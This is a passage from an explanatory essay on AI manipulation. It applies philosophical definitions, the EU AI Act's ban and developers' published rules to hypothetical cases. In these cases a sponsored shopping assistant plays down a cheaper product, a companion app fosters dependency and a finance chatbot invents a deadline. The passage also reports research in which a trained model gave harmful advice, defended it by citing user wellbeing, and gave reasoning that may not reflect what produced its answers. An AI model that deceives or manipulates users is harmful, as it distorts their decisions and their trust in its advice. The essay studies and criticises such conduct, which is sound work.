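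Ines meets the first condition if she thinks a quiet motor is a good reason to buy a washing machine. She does fairly well on the second, because her badge shows Leo what she is there for and he can allow for it. She doesn't volunteer that B is cheaper. Dowding and Oprea don't expect full disclosure, but they suggest asking what one would want to know oneself before deciding, and Leo would surely want to know the price. Since they think manipulation comes in degrees, they could call this mild manipulation, or none if Leo can see B's price for himself.

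The assistant does much worse on honesty. Leo relies on it as an impartial adviser, and he would need to know about the payment to judge its advice. The first condition is harder to apply, because it is unclear what it would mean for a program to find a reason suitable. Asking the program wouldn't help much. When Williams and colleagues had their trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, and such reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer. It makes more sense to ask whether the people who wrote its instructions found the reason suitable. In the book experiment, the sponsored titles were chosen at random, so nobody had judged that those books deserved more praise than the rest.

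Dowding and Oprea add a hypothetical disclosure test for influences that don't openly give reasons, such as the order of products on a shelf. They ask what an honest influencer would have to say, how embarrassing it would be to say it, and whether the target would feel manipulated on hearing it. The answers indicate how manipulative the influence is. Ines could say, "I work for this company and I'd like you to buy its machine," and Leo would not mind. The assistant's provider would have to say, "The maker of A pays us, so we looked for faults in B." Nora's app would have to say something like, "People stay longer if we tell them we need them."

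The test separates Ines from the assistant, but embarrassment is an unreliable measure because Egon, who thinks other people's beliefs need only be useful to him, would make any of these statements cheerfully. The target's reaction is a better guide, and the book experiment comes close to testing it. Most people who had kept their book still kept it after learning about the promotion. But that shows only that they liked the book, and they may still have resented how the chatbot sold it to them.

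People who saw the labels already knew which books were sponsored, yet learning the full story reduced the share who kept their book by as much as it did in the other persuasion groups. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the label showed that a product was sponsored but did not help people recognise the model's arguments as persuasion. If so, telling Leo that A is sponsored would not be full disclosure, because he would also need to know that the assistant was playing down B.

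### Every seller wants something

The provider can reply that every seller has its own goals. Ines wants her commission, but the way she and Leo use each other is no more wrong than the way waiters and customers do. On Kleingeld's reading, she treats him properly as long as she sells to him, as a matter of principle, only if he agrees to buy on those terms.

So the profit motive isn't enough to condemn the assistant's provider. The provider would also have to use Leo's trust in an adviser to sell to him, and be willing to do so without his agreement. An instruction to hide the sponsorship would be good evidence of that willingness, because there is little point in hiding it unless some customers would object. No such evidence is needed in Nora's case, because she has already said she is leaving.

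A provider that made its advertising depend on users' agreement would give them a real chance to refuse. OpenAI lets free users turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages, and anyone can avoid ads by paying for a more expensive plan. This is roughly what Kleingeld's condition requires, although a company might offer the choice only to avoid complaints, like the dictator who asks for consent because resistance is a nuisance.

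A provider can use someone merely as a means without manipulating him. Suppose the assistant's provider secretly earns the same commission on every washing machine, and the assistant recommends whichever suits Leo best. Leo might be annoyed that nobody told him about the commission, and if the provider would have ignored his objection, it uses him merely as a means. But the comparison he gets is fair, and it would be strange to say that the assistant manipulated him.

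The reverse is also possible. Leo might agree to sponsored recommendations in return for a free service, when the provider would have respected a refusal. If the assistant then plays down B so subtly that he can't correct for it, he still chooses from a distorted comparison. His agreement makes this less objectionable, just as Tonya's request made it less objectionable for Irving to frighten her, but he might buy the wrong machine because he believed B was worse than it is.

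## The EU ban on manipulative AI: a law that requires both impaired choice and harm

Whether the assistant broke the law by playing down machine B depends on where Leo lives. In the European Union, the most directly relevant law is the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sorts AI systems by risk and bans some practices outright. Its ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), has applied since February 2025. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

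The Act doesn't define "manipulative", but it lists what a regulator must establish. The wording below is from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which quote the article in full.

| Words of the article | What they require | Type of condition |
|---|---|---|
| "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" | An influence that people don't perceive, like the cinema advert | Rational agency (bypassing) |
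| or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" | An alternative to subliminal techniques | Rational agency, as the Commission reads it |
| "with the objective, or the effect" | Either the aim or the result is enough | Neither, since this concerns intent |
| "materially distorting the behaviour" of people | A substantial change in what they do | Rational agency, read with the next clause |
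| "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision" | Damage to how they decide | Rational agency |
| a decision "they would not have otherwise taken" | The influence makes the difference | Neither, since a good argument can do this too |
| "significant harm", caused or reasonably likely | Serious damage to someone | Against interests, roughly |

The system must meet all of these conditions, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique and the distorted behaviour, and between that behaviour and the harm.

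The last clause matches the against-interests condition only roughly. Any loss to the target satisfies that condition, but the Act requires significant harm. The Act also counts harm to "another person or group of persons". If a chatbot manipulated Othello as Iago does, Desdemona's death would satisfy the clause even if Othello prospered.

The ban doesn't depend on whether the provider uses anyone merely as a means. The Commission says the ban aims to stop AI from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends", but a regulator doesn't have to prove that a system did this.

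An earlier draft was much closer to the strict bypassing account. As *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) points out, it covered only covert subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour, and only physical or psychological harm. It would not have covered Jones's Bible quotations, even if a chatbot had delivered them and the harm had been severe. The amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, quoted in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023), added manipulative and deceptive techniques, the words "or the effect of", and the clause about informed decisions. They also dropped the restriction to physical and psychological harm, but required the harm to be significant.

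### How the Commission reads the ban

The Commission's guidelines are the best indication of how regulators will apply the article, but they aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

According to the Commission, a technique can be "purposefully" manipulative even if nobody intends the manipulation. A system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rate them highly, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. In one of the Commission's examples, a wellbeing chatbot meant to encourage healthy habits exploits some users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise without rest or water. If the provider could reasonably expect some of them to follow the advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, and took no suitable precautions, the ban applies even though the provider wanted none of this. If the manipulation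 is incidental and the provider has taken precautions, the system falls outside the ban. This is close to Marcia Baron's idea that recklessness can be enough for manipulation, and it means that Priya's alert B wouldn't escape the ban just because nobody had planned it.

The Commission is less consistent about whether manipulation must be hidden. It says the ban covers techniques people notice but can't resist, which would include the adverts that wore Zaire down. But when contrasting manipulation with persuasion, it says that people being manipulated are unaware of the techniques or their impact, and that this takes away their freedom of choice. A company that read only the second passage might conclude that an open plea to Nora not to log off could never be a problem.

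The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotion as well as reason. The persuader has to be open about the system's aims and give accurate, relevant information that people can assess for themselves. The Commission thinks a language-learning system that uses subliminal techniques is not manipulative if it is open about them and users freely agree. It also says that manipulation "often" benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense, so this is a common sign of manipulation but not a requirement.

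Harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission suggests judging whether it is significant by its severity, duration and reversibility, and by how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Small psychological harms can add up over time. The Commission's example is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and so raises the risk of suicide.

Another example is a kind manipulator like Irving: a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The Commission says the ban doesn't apply, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. But the Commission discusses this chatbot under a heading about manipulative, deceptive and exploitative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm. It therefore seems to accept that a system can manipulate people for their own good, and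 treats harm as a condition for banning manipulation, not for calling something manipulation.

### Amendments and enforcement in 2026

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 5 to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, but left point (a) unchanged. The new bans took effect on 2 December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban on intimate images shows that the EU can make a ban depend on consent without requiring proof of significant harm in each case. It isn't about manipulation, though, because nobody has to influence the person in the picture.

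National authorities enforce the Act against most AI systems, but the Commission's AI Office oversees systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). If a large AI company ran Leo's assistant on its own model, he would therefore complain to the AI Office. He could use its online complaint tool, but he would have to give his name (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

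The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, asking providers of general-purpose models about safety and security, copyright, and training data. These topics fall under separate duties from Article 5(1)(a). Under those duties, however, providers of the most advanced models must address harmful manipulation as one of several large-scale risks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

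In September the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would require companion apps open to minors, and many general chatbots, to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, observes that Article 5 was not designed with such relationships in mind, and asks how a provider could test for harm that may only emerge over time. The proposal might protect Nora if she were fifteen, but as an adult she would still have to rely mainly on existing law.

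### Four euros and forty thousand

Suppose Elif uses Penny, a chatbot that helps people manage their money. Penny offers her an add-on for a single payment of €4 and falsely says that the price will double in two minutes. The system has learned that Elif gives in when she is hurried, and she buys the add-on, which she would have turned down if she had known there was no deadline.

The ban doesn't apply to this case. Penny used a deceptive technique that worked by impairing Elif's ability to make an informed decision, but €4 is not a significant harm. If Penny did the same to five million people, the provider would make €20 million, and the Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant. But it also says the effects on individuals must be "material and significant in each case", so many small losses don't add up to a significant harm. The ban might apply if Penny took €4 from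 Elif every day, or if Elif could barely afford food.

In a changed version of the service, Penny doesn't hurry Elif or hide anything. It argues that she should put her savings of €40,000 into one small drug company, because she wants to open a restaurant and a large gain is the only way she could afford one soon. It tells her that most such companies fail, that she could lose everything, and that its provider earns a commission. It also sets out the best arguments against investing. Elif checks the figures, thinks about it for a month, invests, and loses everything.

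The harm is serious, and the provider could have foreseen it. The ban still doesn't apply, because Penny used no manipulative or deceptive technique and Elif understood what she was doing. She may have a claim under other law, such as the rules on investment advice.

The first version meets every condition except significant harm, while the second involves significant harm but not impaired choice. The first is manipulation under both philosophical definitions. It meets the combined definition because Elif is €4 worse off and the provider uses her merely as a means, assuming it would do this whether or not she agreed. The second is manipulation under neither definition, assuming the provider would have accepted a refusal. The Act therefore requires more harm than even the combined definition does.

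### Whether a ban should require significant harm

Lawmakers may still have good reasons for requiring harm. The Commission says that regulators should read the bans narrowly because the fines are very large. A regulator can also count lost savings or hospital admissions more easily than it can show that someone's thinking was impaired. Without evidence of harm, a case could depend on conflicting testimony from psychologists.

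However, the argument from proof is weaker than it looks, because a harm threshold requires the regulator to prove harm as well as impairment. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that significant harm will be difficult to prove for chatbots. When someone becomes depressed after months with a companion app, the provider can blame a divorce or a lost job. EU consumer law has no such threshold. A regulator only has to show that an unfair commercial practice is likely to make an average consumer take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken.

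Free expression is a better reason for requiring harm. A rule against impairing people's decisions, with no further limit, might cover a charity's chatbot that makes a famine sound slightly worse than it is, or a campaigner's chatbot that leaves out the other side's best point. Cautious companies would probably also block much legitimate speech. Requiring serious harm keeps regulators out of most of these disputes. But a ban can be limited in other ways. The 2026 regulation justifies its restrictions on intimate images as closely tailored, partly because they cover only realistic images of identifiable people and don't apply where the person has consented.

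Advertising raises a similar worry, since nearly all of it tries to get people to buy things they otherwise wouldn't. But the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, already state that common and legitimate commercial practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation, and an honest advert doesn't appreciably impair anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The harm threshold is needed only to exempt adverts that do impair this ability, and it isn't obvious why they should be exempt.

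The main argument against the threshold is that a system like Penny can take a little from many people, none of whom loses enough to meet it. Elif still has some protection, because consumer law forbids misleading commercial practices even when the loss is small. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that EU law already strictly regulates manipulation that relies on personal data or takes place on online platforms.

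The protection is weaker outside commerce. Suppose a political party's chatbot misleads Sanne about the party's priorities and she votes for it. She has bought nothing, and it would be hard to show that one vote did anyone significant harm. Since October 2025, EU rules have required explicit consent before a campaign uses people's personal data to target online political adverts at them. Jongepier and Wieland might welcome this rule, but it wouldn't stop a chatbot from misleading every voter in the same way, because that doesn't require personal data.

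The threshold seems reasonable for a ban with fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover, but not as a general limit on what the law may forbid. A lesser penalty for impaired choice alone, like the one in consumer law for sales, could cover cases such as Sanne's. It would need an exemption for ordinary political argument, which is often one-sided.

In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein argues that Kantians and welfarists should both accept, for different reasons, a moral right not to be manipulated by companies or officials. Unlike the EU ban, his proposed law would start with practices that amount to theft, including some that may not count as fraud. This approach suits Elif's €4 well, because taking a small sum is still theft, and it would leave the open argument about the shares alone. It does less for Nora and Sanne, who lose some time and a vote, and it would need updating whenever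 companies found a new trick.

### Definitions that developers wrote for their own use

An AI company that wants its model not to manipulate people can act on a suspicion without proving anything in court, so developers' definitions rely much less on harm than the EU ban does.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Its main rule on manipulation is that Claude should not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass someone's rational agency, and should appeal to emotion or self-interest only when this is accurate and relevant. This is a fairly broad rational-agency condition, since exploiting a weakness counts even if the person is still reasoning. Another test, much like Dowding and Oprea's hypothetical disclosure, is that something has probably gone wrong if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing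 someone.

The other condition appears in the constitution's list of protections that businesses using Claude can't remove. One is that Claude should not manipulate users "against their interests", for example through false urgency, exploiting emotions, or threats. The same item requires Claude to follow the general rules on honesty and manipulation, and Penny's false deadline breaks both those rules and this protection. The phrase "against their interests" therefore probably describes what an unscrupulous business is most likely to ask for, rather than permitting manipulation that benefits the user.

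Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, the assistant must never steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. These methods damage people's reasoning, so the rule contains a rational-agency condition, although it doesn't define "psychological manipulation". The rule also depends on whose ends the influence serves, which brings it closer to the Kantian answer than Anthropic's rule is. It doesn't require the user to be harmed. The assistant used selective emphasis on Leo, though it was serving a sponsor's agenda rather than its own.

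*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) calls AI manipulative if it relies on exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or on misrepresenting information, and rationally persuasive if it relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning or other trustworthy evidence. This is again a rational-agency definition, and it may be too broad, since some heuristics work well, such as guessing that the larger of two cities is the one you have heard of.

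They also distinguish the harm persuasion causes through its outcome from the harm in the process itself, and think that efforts to reduce harm have focused too much on outcomes. Elif's €40,000 is an outcome harm, while the false deadline's effect on her decision is a process harm, however little she paid. But Google DeepMind does use a harm condition when deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards. The threshold for harmful manipulation that it added to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with harm "at severe scale".
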